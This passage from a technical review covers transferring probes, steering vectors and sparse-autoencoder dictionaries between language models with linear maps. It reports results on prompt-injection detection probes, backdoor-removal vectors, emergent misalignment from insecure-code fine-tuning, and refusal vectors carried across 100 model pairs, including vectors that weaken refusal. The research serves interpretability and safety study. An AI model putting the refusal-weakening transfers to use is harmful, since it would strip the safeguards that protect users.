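The steering score is the carried vector's effect divided by the native vector's, with both scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent, and the carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent. The steering vectors kept less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases, and the exception was sentiment carried from Llama to Qwen.

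This is only a tendency by the standards the researchers set in advance. They counted a role as strongly shared between two models if it scored at least 80 per cent, and weakly shared if it scored below 50 per cent. Nine cases were inconclusive because the steering score fell between these limits. One case was strong on probing and weak on steering, and two were strong on both.

Measuring the probes by AUC also makes them look better preserved than they are. The native probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and at that level a probe can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85 per cent of its above-chance AUC. The carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of the separation, and on that measure they did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. The maps were also less accurate on the concept texts than on neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps'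 training data. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, the gap between probes and steering was wider and did not depend on the scale. Probes kept 89 to 96 per cent, and steering kept 30 to 79 per cent.

The evidence for the transport rules themselves is stronger. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the tests with the rules swapped.

| Tool and models | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
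| Probes carried into Gemma | 86 to 91% | −10 to 17% |
| Other probes | 81 to 91% | 62 to 87% |
| Steering vectors carried from Gemma | 62 to 81% | −13 to 7% |
| Other steering vectors | 44 to 93% | 21 to 85% |

Outside Gemma, using the wrong rule often makes results only slightly worse, so somebody who tested only Llama and Qwen might not notice. Gemma's mean differences contain a large component that has little to do with the concept. They scored only about 0.6 as probes in Gemma itself, but they steered it well.

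### A closer fit can carry a probe less well

Alpman and Altun found that how well a map predicts the target model's activations is a poor guide to choosing one. They carried probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. The four main tasks were to detect harmful conversations, unsafe requests, true answers and difficult mathematics problems.

Fitted on 600 sentences, the Procrustes map produced predictions with an average cosine of 0.60 with the real activations. Ridge regression and four more flexible methods, including small neural networks, reached 0.66 to 0.71. But the probes carried by the Procrustes map had a median AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the other methods. Fitting the maps on 20,000 sentences did not change the order.

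The penalty explains this. Suppose two models have identical activations, with a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and λ equals the number of texts. Ridge regression multiplies the first coordinate by 100/101, or about 0.99, and the second by 1/2, so a probe (1, 1) becomes (0.99, 0.5). Halving the second coordinate hardly affects the prediction error, because that coordinate varies so little, but it badly damages the probe if the concept lies along that coordinate. A rotation fitted to the same activations would leave the probe at (1, 1).

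Real probes use low-variance directions. The quarter of directions with the most variance held 97.3 per cent of the variance in the 20,000 sentences, but 39.6 per cent of the native probe for mathematical difficulty lay outside them. Ridge regression compressed the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most.

Sadeghi and Becker did not find the same advantage for rotations. Rotation and ridge regression carried probes about equally well in 10 of their 12 cases, but ridge regression was clearly better for sentiment probes carried into Gemma (86 and 91 per cent, against 57 and 76). A rotation can't stretch activations, so it may do worse when two models stretch theirs very differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests vectors that promote a single word, rather than probes, and reports that rotation matched or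 beat ridge regression in the late layers in 49 of 56 pairs. A sensible approach is to fit both maps and compare them on whatever labelled examples exist.

The choice of probe also matters, because the best probe for the old model is not always the best one to carry to the new one. Alpman and Altun got the best results by carrying the plain difference of means, which kept 86 per cent of the native above-chance AUC on truthfulness and 95 to more than 99 per cent on the other three tasks. Logistic regression probes, tuned for accuracy on the source model, did worse on average. They rely more on low-variance directions, which correspond less well between models.

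This seems to conflict with the results of Sadeghi and Becker, whose carried probes were not differences of means. For truthfulness they used the family member with λ equal to the average variance, and it kept at least 81 per cent. Alpman and Altun tried the same formula on the same truthfulness dataset, and it kept only 56 per cent. Different models and prompts may explain part of the gap, but the amount of text is a likely cause, since Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts and Alpman and Altun on 600. When Alpman and Altun increased the number of sentences to 20,000, the logistic probes improved from 0.820 to 0.863, while the difference of means rose only from 0.882 to 0.891. The difference of means is therefore the safer choice when there is little text.

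The kind of text matters too. For a difference-of-means probe that detects prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), replacing 600 encyclopedia sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the AUC on an unfamiliar test set from 0.781 to 0.887. Increasing the encyclopedia sentences to 5,000 produced a smaller gain. Averaging the probes carried from several model families closed 38 to 46 per cent of the remaining gap to the native probe on three tasks.

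The relative representations of Bakker and Louizos describe an activation by its angles to fixed example texts. Across the 30 pairs, the Procrustes map beat this method by 0.11 AUC with logistic probes and 0.19 with differences of means. With the threshold set to give 5 per cent false alarms on the target model's own safe prompts, the carried difference of means caught 81.1 per cent of unsafe prompts and the native one caught 86.0 per cent.

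But a native probe needed few labelled examples to match the carried one: at most 4 for unsafe requests, 19 for harmful conversations, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for mathematical difficulty. Carrying a probe is therefore mainly useful when the original labelled texts are private or lost. Carried probes are also less suitable for predicting what a model will do. A probe for whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user fell from 0.78 to 0.71, partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so the correct labels were different.

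### Converting a whole dictionary

An SAE needs both transport rules, because each latent reads an activation with its encoder and writes to it with its decoder. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used both rules to turn a small model's SAE into one for a larger model of the same family. They call the pair of maps a stitch. They trained M and N together on the sum of four errors, one for each map and one for each round trip from a model to the other and back. The round-trip terms train the maps to undo each other as far as the different widths allow.

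To apply the small model's SAE to an activation y from the larger model, bring y down to the small model, run the SAE and send the reconstruction back up. The encoder's input is then Ny + n, so the latent strengths are

f = σ(E(Ny + n) + b) = σ(ENy + En + b)

and the reconstruction is M(Df + c) + m. These formulas have the same form as an ordinary SAE, so the three steps collapse into one SAE for the larger model:

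E′ = EN, b′ = En + b

D′ = MD, c′ = Mc + m

Each encoder row follows the probe rule, and each decoder column follows the steering rule. The latents keep their order, and the new SAE runs without the small model.

Chen and colleagues tested the converted SAEs before any further training.

| Small model → larger model | Explained variance, small → larger | Loss increase, small → larger |
|---|---|---|
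| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 83% → 48% | 0.36 → 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 89% → 61% | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → Gemma 2 9B | 79% → 58% | 0.50 → 0.85 |

These dictionaries are poor partly because the two models have different dimensions. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768. The converted SAE's inputs and outputs all pass through the 512-dimensional space, so it can't detect or reconstruct anything in the remaining 256 dimensions, however good the map is.

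The maps also lose information. Chen and colleagues ran text through the early layers of one model, converted the activations with the map, and finished the computation in the other model. Going from GPT-2 small to medium gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's own 3.07, so the smaller model seems to have limited the result. Going from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36), so the smaller model's weaker knowledge can't explain that result.

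The converted SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M from converted weights and from random ones. To reach about 90 per cent explained variance, the SAEs that started from converted weights needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation. This includes the computation for the stitch, which is about 1 per cent of a full SAE training run. The converted latents' directions also rotated less during training than those that started at random, which suggests that many were already close to their final directions.

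Converting a small model's SAE saves computation only if that SAE has already been trained. The researchers estimate that a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations on Pythia-70M and 12 × 10¹⁶ on Pythia-160M. Even if conversion halves the second figure, training both SAEs takes about 14 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than training the larger one directly. For small dictionaries, conversion doesn't save enough computation to justify training the stitch. The advantage also shrinks with longer training. In the curves fitted to the results for both the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, loss falls more slowly with added computation when training starts from a converted SAE.

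A shared dictionary may carry more information between separate models than a map between their raw activations. In the SharedSAE experiments, Ognev and colleagues used a shared dictionary to encode one model's activation and decode it into another's space. This beat the best linear map with an offset on all twelve pairs. However, they had used the target model's own activations to help select the latents, which gave the shared dictionary an advantage.

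### Which latents and vectors survive the conversion

Chen and colleagues divided latents into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its grammar but changing its topic, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. A latent counts as structural if it is active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it is active on only some, such as one for food.

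They then estimated each latent's contribution to the prediction of the actual next token by multiplying the latent's strength by how much its decoder direction favours that token. A latent transfers well if its contributions in the two models are correlated. Structural latents mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that a larger model uses its extra dimensions for more specific meanings, which would leave some of the small model's semantic latents without a close match, but they did not test this directly. The rewriting method is also noisy, and a correlation doesn't show that the larger model uses the latent in the same way.

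A few latents with known functions gave more direct evidence. One latent that weakens an attention head in GPT-2 small also weakened a head in GPT-2 medium after conversion. Unexpectedly, it also seemed to increase attention elsewhere in the larger model.

Single vectors also transferred well in some cases and poorly in others. A probe trained on Pythia-70M's full activations was about as accurate on converted activations from Pythia-160M as a native probe. Probes on a few converted SAE latents did well on most datasets, but needed retraining for those on programming languages and human languages. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language. In the 2B model, the German vector from the 9B model worked on 79 per cent of prompts, and the 2B model's own vector worked on 81 per cent. For Hungarian the figures were 6 and 72 per cent, and for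 Latvian 0 and 50 per cent. Vectors for common languages transferred better, and the maps were trained mostly on English web text.

### Choosing the layers

A map links one layer of the source model to one layer of the target, and researchers usually choose the pair by relative depth, matching layers at the same fraction of the way through each model. A tool from layer 16 of a 32-layer model goes to layer 12 of a 24-layer one. Alpman and Altun paired layers at 60 per cent of the depth. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the small model and chose the layer of the larger model whose activations had the strongest linear correlation with that layer's activations. This method needs only a small sample of text.

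A small layer mismatch may not matter much for probes. Sadeghi and Becker built native probes at ten depths, and from three eighths of the way through the model onward, the AUC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04. Steering was more sensitive to the layer. In Llama, the effect of the truthfulness vector fell from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.01 at layer 28.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the matching instead of fixing it. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of the model that has the tool from a weighted mixture of all the layers of the model that lacks it:

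mixture for layer ℓ = Σⱼ αₗⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation at layer j, and the weights αₗⱼ for each ℓ add up to 1. An attention mechanism computes new weights for each prompt. A matrix and a small neural network, both shared by all layers, then convert the mixture into the other model's coordinates. Relative depth is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The matching weights roughly followed relative depth, but each layer drew on several neighbouring layers. To isolate the effect of the matching, they also trained a version with the same conversion network but with layers paired by relative depth. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the converted activation was closer to the correct activation than to any other,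 and the AUC of a carried probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions.

| Models | Correct match, relative depth | Correct match, learned | Probe AUC, relative depth | Probe AUC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 73% | 83% | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Larger to smaller | 76% | 85% | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Smaller to larger | 69% | 81% | 0.664 | 0.693 |

Learned matching improves the activations more than it improves the probe, which gains between almost nothing and 0.04. The gains in matching were largest for pairs of models from different families. MATCHA is less convenient than an ordinary linear map because it has to collect every layer's activation and run its network on each prompt, while the linear map turns a probe into a single vector for one layer.

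### One connection per model

Separate maps for every pair of models soon become as unwieldy as separate crosscoders. Kim and colleagues avoid this with a shared space. Each model has its own two linear adapters, one into the space and one out of it, and all the models share a small network. The shared space is frozen after training, so adding a new model requires only two new adapters.

The shared space was built from four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, and one probe was trained in it for each of nine concepts. The probes had an average AUC of 0.966 on those four models. On OLMo-2-7B, which was added later without any labels, the average was 0.959, although the probe for biased text fell to 0.853 from at least 0.956. Width was again a problem, because the shared space has 3,072 dimensions and OLMo has 4,096. After a round trip through the space, only 73 per cent of the variance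 in OLMo's activations remained, compared with about 97 per cent or more for the other models when they were added in the same way.

All five models had passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and checked how often the map picked the right text out of 4,096. The models they kept all scored at least 90 per cent, and those they rejected all scored 5 per cent or less. The high scores for shared probes therefore apply only to models that a linear map can link. The test needs no labels, so it can rule out an unsuitable pair before anyone tries to move a tool between them.

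## Do steering vectors still steer after being moved?

A steering vector's effect is harder to preserve than a probe's because the vector has to change what the new model writes, while a probe only needs to rank the model's activations correctly. The vectors that Sadeghi and Becker carried through linear maps kept between 44 and 93 per cent of the native vector's effect. Other researchers report anything from almost nothing to more than 100 per cent.

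### Copying between close relatives

The simplest approach is to copy the vector without a map. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues built steering vectors in the base version of Llama 2 and added them to the chat version, where they still changed the model's behaviour. This fits the evidence that chat training leaves most coordinates in place. Copying can still weaken the effect. Sweeney's copied sentiment vectors had only 65 to 69 per cent of the effect of vectors built in the target model.

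*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) copies steering vectors between reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. Reasoning models write long chains of thought and often stop to reconsider, which wastes words if the answer was already right. Each vector is the average activation at the start of paragraphs where the model reconsiders, minus the average for ordinary paragraphs. Subtracting it makes the model reconsider less.

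An older method, SEAL, finds paragraphs where the model reconsiders by looking for keywords such as "wait". Zhuang and colleagues took 541 of these paragraphs and had the model continue ten times from just before each one. The model reconsidered in at least eight of the ten attempts for only 36 of them. They built a filtered vector from those 36 and also removed directions related to the question's subject. The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

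| Model | No steering | SEAL vector | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

The copied vectors clearly affected both targets. Nemotron's average answer shrank from 1,660 to 1,147 words, and words associated with reconsidering became about half as common. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the effect to the shared architecture and similar training data. A shared architecture alone isn't enough, as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 show, but the developers of both targets started from the source model's weights.

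The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Each answer had a limit of 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the unsteered source model scored only 18.2 per cent, so many answers evidently run out of tokens. Anything that shortens answers may raise accuracy by letting the model finish. The experiment also has no native vectors for the two target models, so recovery cannot be calculated.

Copying a steering vector can also fail between related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested a direction for cognitive biases, such as neglecting base rates, on 470 items. The direction steered an instruction-tuned model, but the same protocol did not work cleanly on a related model trained to reason at length.

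### The first mapped vectors

Three 2025 papers moved steering vectors between models of different sizes. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used models with up to 3 billion parameters. It transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Each map between the models' activations was fitted on data for the task itself, and most were autoencoders, small neural networks that can learn nonlinear maps. Linear maps with an offset gave mixed or negative results.

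*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear map between models without running any text through them. At its last step, a language model compares the final activation with each token's unembedding vector, and the tokens that match best become the most likely. Adding a token's unembedding to the final activation therefore makes that token more likely. Because the residual stream carries additions forward, a vector added at an earlier layer may work partly in the same way. If so, a map that converts one model's unembeddings into another's should also convert the first model's steering vectors.

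Lee and colleagues fitted this map by least squares on 100,000 tokens. The map requires both models to have the same tokens and a similar arrangement of token vectors. To check the arrangement, they computed the cosines between the vectors of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the cosines across models. The correlations were high for most pairs within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but low for Gemma 2.

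They then carried vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into the 8-billion-parameter one. They measured how often the model chose an answer that showed the behaviour over one that did not. In most cases, increasing the steering strength changed this rate in a similar way for carried and native vectors. Carried vectors also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models about as well as native ones on 1,199 prompts.

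The unembedding shortcut works less well in early layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares it with maps fitted at the layer where the steering happens, using vectors that each promote a single word. The score is the correlation between the side effects of the carried and native vectors on 2,499 other words. Halfway through the model, the unembedding map scored 0.68 and a rotation fitted at that layer scored 0.78. Between a fifth and a third of the way through, the unembedding map scored 0.44 to 0.48 and the fitted rotations scored 0.85 to 0.86. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of words scored no better than zero.

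Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that a linear map with an offset links any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They fitted one between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 10 million tokens of the Pile, adding chatbot conversations for the chat models. Refusal vectors moved between the models had about the same effect as native ones in both directions, although each point on the curves averages only 15 samples.

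In a wider test, Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model on multiple-choice questions, once with its own (native) vector and once with a vector carried over from the 2B model. They scored each question by the model's preference for one answer over the other, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated on most tasks. This is weak evidence that the carried vector steers, because the correlation could be high even if it did nothing. Suppose three questions score −2, 0 and 3 without steering, and the native vector raises each score by 1, to −1, 1 and 4. A carried vector with no effect would leave the scores at −2, 0 and 3, which still correlate perfectly with the native ones. The low squared error they also report is a better check, but its meaning depends on how much the native vector changed the scores.

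The formula in the paper also keeps the map's offset, which should cancel, so it adds the same extra push to every carried vector.

Another argument in the paper does not hold up. Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 16,384 decoder directions of a 9B SAE to those of a 2B SAE. They report an error of about 114, much less than for random matrices, and conclude that the two sets are close to linearly related. But the directions in Google's SAEs have length 1, so the largest possible error is √16,384 = 128. A fit with 3,584 coordinates to unrelated directions would by chance leave an error of about

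128 × √(1 − 3,584 / 16,384) = 113

The match is therefore no better than chance. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. There is also no reason to expect a match, because latent 17 of one SAE has no special connection with latent 17 of another.

### When random vectors work too

In their main results, Lee and Bello compare carried vectors only with native ones. Much of the other early work does the same, and Jiralerspong and Bricken did not test random vectors when they translated sycophancy with a crosscoder. If any vector of the same size changed the behaviour just as much, the effect would not be due to the carried vector's direction.

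Syed (2026) made this comparison in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four chat models from different families, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then began to put code into answers to ordinary questions. Syed counted these answers on 115 prompts unrelated to coding.

The steering vector is the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's. Subtracting a model's own vector removed code from 21 to 51 of its answers. In three of the four models, random vectors of the same length changed at most two answers, so the vector's direction mattered. The result for Gemma depended on which random vector Syed drew.

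Syed then carried each vector to the other three models by ridge regression. Six of the twelve transfers reduced the amount of code substantially.

| Transfer | Answers with code, before → after | Reduction | Native vector's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 → 27 | 43 | 38 |
| Qwen → Llama | 79 → 33 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 → 30 | 25 | 38 |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 → 56 | 23 | 51 |
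| Gemma → Ministral | 55 → 35 | 20 | 38 |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 → 69 | 13 | 51 |

All six carried vectors failed Syed's specificity test, including those in the first two rows, whose recoveries of about 113 and 90 per cent would look like a success in most papers. A vector passed only if every control had less than half its effect, and random vectors, or vectors at right angles to the carried one, often worked about as well.

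The experiment's design may help explain this. Syed steered at the last layer and only on the last token of the prompt, so the vector directly affected only the first token of the answer. Any push large enough to change that token might lead the model away from writing code. If the maps also made vectors longer than the native ones, the random vectors would have been longer too, because Syed matched their length to that of the mapped vectors. That would explain why random vectors worked in the transfers but not in the tests within one model. Syed also suspects that the targets were sensitive to disturbance in general.

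*Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Armstrong and colleagues, it found that steering carried over for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Pinto (2026) reports in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* that Agarwal measured success by a win rate at a chosen steering strength, and warns that a test at one strength is not enough to show what a transfer changed.

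### A test on 110 pairs

In November 2026, Armstrong and colleagues ran a much larger test with random controls. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. Refusal was the only behaviour they steered. One model rarely refused anything and could not serve as a target, so the refusal results cover 100 pairs. They also tested a direction that scores possible answers for correctness and a sentiment probe, but these only read activations.

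For each pair, they fitted a ridge map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. They applied the map to the source's refusal vector, rescaled the result to the length of the target's own vector, and added it to the target's activations. They then measured the share of 64 harmless prompts that the target refused. They compared vectors at the lowest strength at which the target's own vector made it refuse at least half of these prompts.

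The carried vectors for strengthening refusal recovered 54 per cent of the native effect. When Armstrong and colleagues added 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, without labels, to the text used to fit the map, recovery rose to 102 per cent. Random vectors recovered at most 1 per cent, whether they were created in the target or carried over from the source. For weakening refusal, recovery rose from 71 to 82 per cent, and random vectors recovered at most 2 per cent.

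For example, without steering, Llama-3.1-70B answers when asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. It still answers when steered with the vector carried over from Qwen2.5-7B through the general map. When the map includes the relevant prompts, the carried vector makes Llama refuse in exactly the same words as its own vector does.

Few extra prompts were needed. With 16 of each kind, recovery averaged 102 per cent over 500 runs. It reached at least 80 per cent in 97 per cent of the runs, and the lowest was 44 per cent. Most of the weak runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target. That model's own vector has one of the smallest effects, so small changes in that effect change the recovery percentage a lot.

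A recovery above 100 per cent means only that the carried vector had a slightly larger effect than the native one at the chosen strength. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused at each strength, averaged over the ten targets. Strength is a multiple of the typical length of the target's activations.

| Vector added | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 2% | 9% | 27% | 66% | 88% | 74% |
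| Carried, relevant prompts added | 2% | 10% | 28% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Carried, general map | 2% | 7% | 21% | 45% | 62% | 53% |
| Random source vector, carried | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 67 per cent with the general map and 95 per cent with the relevant prompts added. The benefit of adding them therefore doesn't depend on the strength, though the exact figures do. Pinto also found that the measured effect depends on the strength, in a different kind of transfer where the same model moves from ordinary chat to working as an agent with tools. For one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, the effect as an agent ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat, depending on the strength. For one in Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 0.84 to 10.05 times. Either vector could have appeared stronger or weaker after the move if tested at only one strength.

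### The coverage score

We can see why the fitting text matters so much from a short calculation. Suppose a target activation equals a matrix A times the source activation, plus an offset and random noise. If δ is the source model's steering vector, the right vector for the target model is Aδ.

Ridge regression gives a shrunken version of A because of its penalty λ. If the source activations have a total squared variation s along one of their principal directions, the map keeps this share of it:

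s / (s + λ)

Let S be the matrix that applies this shrinkage to every direction. Averaged over the noise, the carried vector is then ASδ instead of Aδ. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the share of the source vector's length that remains after the shrinkage:

c = ‖Sδ‖ / ‖δ‖

A score of 1 means the text fully covers the vector. If the text never varies along the vector, the score is 0 and the carried vector is also 0 on average.

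They also proved a limit on the angle θ between the average carried vector and the right one:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖Aδ‖

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any direction, so κ compares that with how much A stretches the steering vector. It is 1 if A stretches every direction equally, and larger if A stretches some other direction more than the steering vector.

Take two identical models, so κ is 1, and the steering vector (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that ordinary questions vary a lot along the first coordinate and hardly vary along the second, while the relevant prompts vary along both.

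| Fitting text | Variation along each coordinate | Shares kept | Carried vector | Coverage | Actual angle | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 99λ and λ/9 | 0.99 and 0.1 | (0.59, 0.08) | 0.60 | 45° | 53° |
| With relevant prompts | 99λ and 9λ | 0.99 and 0.9 | (0.59, 0.72) | 0.93 | 3° | 21° |

The angle between the carried vector and the right one can be smaller than the limit. With κ at 1, the limit is 26 degrees for a score of 0.9 and about 6 degrees for a score of 0.995. The actual scores for refusal were similar, averaging 0.88 with the general map and 0.995 with the relevant prompts.

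But κ depends on A, which nobody knows exactly. If κ is 2, a score of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 61 degrees, and if κ is 3, the same score sets no limit on the angle. The formula explains why coverage should help, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a vector will work in a particular target.

The measured scores mostly follow the prediction. The table also includes the correctness direction on two question sets, ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). A negative recovery means answers chosen with the carried direction were less accurate than those the target chose with no tool.

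| Text used to fit the map | Refusal: coverage, recovery | ARC: coverage, recovery | TruthfulQA: coverage, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 0.46, 2% | 0.31, −65% | 0.32, 15% |
| General questions | 0.88, 54% | 0.58, 16% | 0.64, 77% |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 0.96, 88% | 0.77, 73% | 0.73, 82% |
| General, plus prompts from the same dataset | 0.995, 102% | 0.83, 88% | 0.93, 98% |

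The ARC column shows that fitting text on the right subject may not be enough. The general questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery was only 16 per cent. The correctness direction reads a question followed by a possible answer, and the general questions came without answers. The fitting text also has to produce the kind of activation in which the tool works.

For refusal, runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. These cut-offs don't apply to other tools. Recovery was 77 per cent for TruthfulQA with a score of 0.64, but only 73 per cent for ARC with a score of 0.77. The score also didn't predict which pairs of models would do best with the general map. Apart from the choice of λ, it uses only the source's activations, so it contains almost no information about the target.

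Armstrong and colleagues also carried the two reading tools from four base models to their chat versions. With the relevant prompts in the map, they recovered 99 per cent on TruthfulQA, 101 per cent on sentiment and 80 per cent on ARC. They did not try refusal here, because base models don't refuse reliably.

### How much of the disagreement coverage explains

Coverage best explains why maps fail across subject areas. Three of the same researchers had reported in an earlier paper that a map fitted on one subject could fail badly on another. To find out why, Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on each of the nine subject areas and tested them on all nine, using activations from halfway through each model. They scored the maps by R², with the average activation for the tested subject as the baseline.

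| Fitting text | Tested on | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | The same subject | 0.48 |
| One subject | The other eight | −1.94 |
| Eight subjects | The ninth | −0.62 |
| All nine subjects | All nine | 0.47 |

When maps were fitted on one subject and tested on another, 90% of the combinations had a negative score. On average, these maps did worse than one fitted on randomly mismatched pairs of activations, which scored −1.44. Yet a single map fitted on all nine subjects did almost as well as nine separate maps. The models therefore correspond across all nine subjects, and the single-subject maps failed on other subjects because they had to extrapolate.

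A more flexible map doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and colleagues also fitted a nonlinear map on the same general questions, and it recovered 54 per cent of refusal steering, the same as the linear map.

A map with a negative R² can still carry steering vectors accurately. Suppose two activations on a new subject are 1 and 3, and a map predicts 3 and 5. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3. The difference between the two predictions is still 2, which is correct. If a map shifts all of a subject's activations by the same amount, the shift cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, so the steering vector is unaffected.

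Low coverage could also explain why some of Chen and colleagues' language vectors transferred poorly, since their maps relied mostly on English web text. Besides the poor results for Hungarian and Latvian, the Bulgarian vector moved from Gemma 2 9B worked on 1 per cent of prompts in the 2B model, compared with 31 per cent for the 2B model's own vector. The Czech figures were 2 and 42 per cent. Vectors for common languages did better, which fits this explanation, but nobody has calculated coverage scores for the language vectors.

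The results for small models conflict with Agarwal's size threshold. When the map included the relevant prompts, the two smallest targets, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97 and 102 per cent of refusal steering. Moving the vector from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B recovered 101 per cent, and moving it from the larger model to the smaller one recovered 96 per cent. But size could still matter for other concepts. Agarwal tested many, and refusal may be unusually easy to transfer because developers train it into most chat models and it has a strong direction in many of them.

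Linear maps gave Oozeer and colleagues mixed results, and coverage doesn't readily explain why. They fitted their maps on the task's own data, which should have provided good coverage. Armstrong and colleagues got 101 per cent refusal recovery from maps fitted on the relevant prompts alone. The two teams used different models and tasks, and either difference could be the reason.

Syed's result is also unresolved, because Armstrong and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. Syed's vector points from the original model's activations to the fine-tuned model's. If Syed fitted the maps only on data from the original models, that data would vary little in this direction, so coverage would be low and the carried vector might be little better than a random one. If the data also included the fine-tuned models, coverage should have been good and something else must explain the result. The behaviours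 differ too. A random disturbance may well stop a model from inserting code, but it is unlikely to make one refuse a harmless request. Repeating the experiment while measuring coverage and rescaling every carried vector to the native length would help separate these explanations.

When nobody knows in advance which prompts are relevant, a developer with several possible source models can still choose between them without labels. Armstrong and colleagues converted each source's activations on general questions, put them into the target in place of its own, and measured how much the target's predictions changed. For each target, they moved the refusal vector from the source whose activations changed the predictions least. This raised average recovery with the general map from 54 to 67 per cent. Always choosing the source that turned out to be best would have given 80 per cent.

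## Does a ported feature still mean the same thing?

The refusal vectors that Armstrong and colleagues carried over only had to make the new model refuse. People expect more of a dictionary latent, because they go on using its label, such as "requests for harmful instructions", after the model has changed. Three tests can show whether the label still fits. The latent should fire (become active) on the same inputs as before, changing it should have the same effect on the output, and the old written description should still predict when it fires.

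### A latent can pass one test and fail another

For the firing test, run the same text through both versions and record the latent's strength on each token i, fᵢ in the old model and gᵢ in the new one. The firing similarity is

Σ fᵢgᵢ / √(Σ fᵢ² × Σ gᵢ²)

The cosine between a latent's firing strengths in the two versions is 1 if the strengths are proportional and 0 if the latent never fires on the same token in both. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and a matching one for effects. To compare the effects of two latents, Suvorikova and colleagues remove each latent's contribution from each activation, record how the output changes, and take the cosine between the two sets of changes. For the description test, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives a language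 model the description and a mixture of texts, half of which activate the latent. The score is the share of texts the model sorts correctly.

Suvorikova and colleagues compare two SAEs on one model, but the formulas work equally well for one latent in two versions of a model. If the later layers act as a fixed matrix, J in the old version and J′ in the new one, then

effect similarity = firing similarity × cos(Jd, J′d′)

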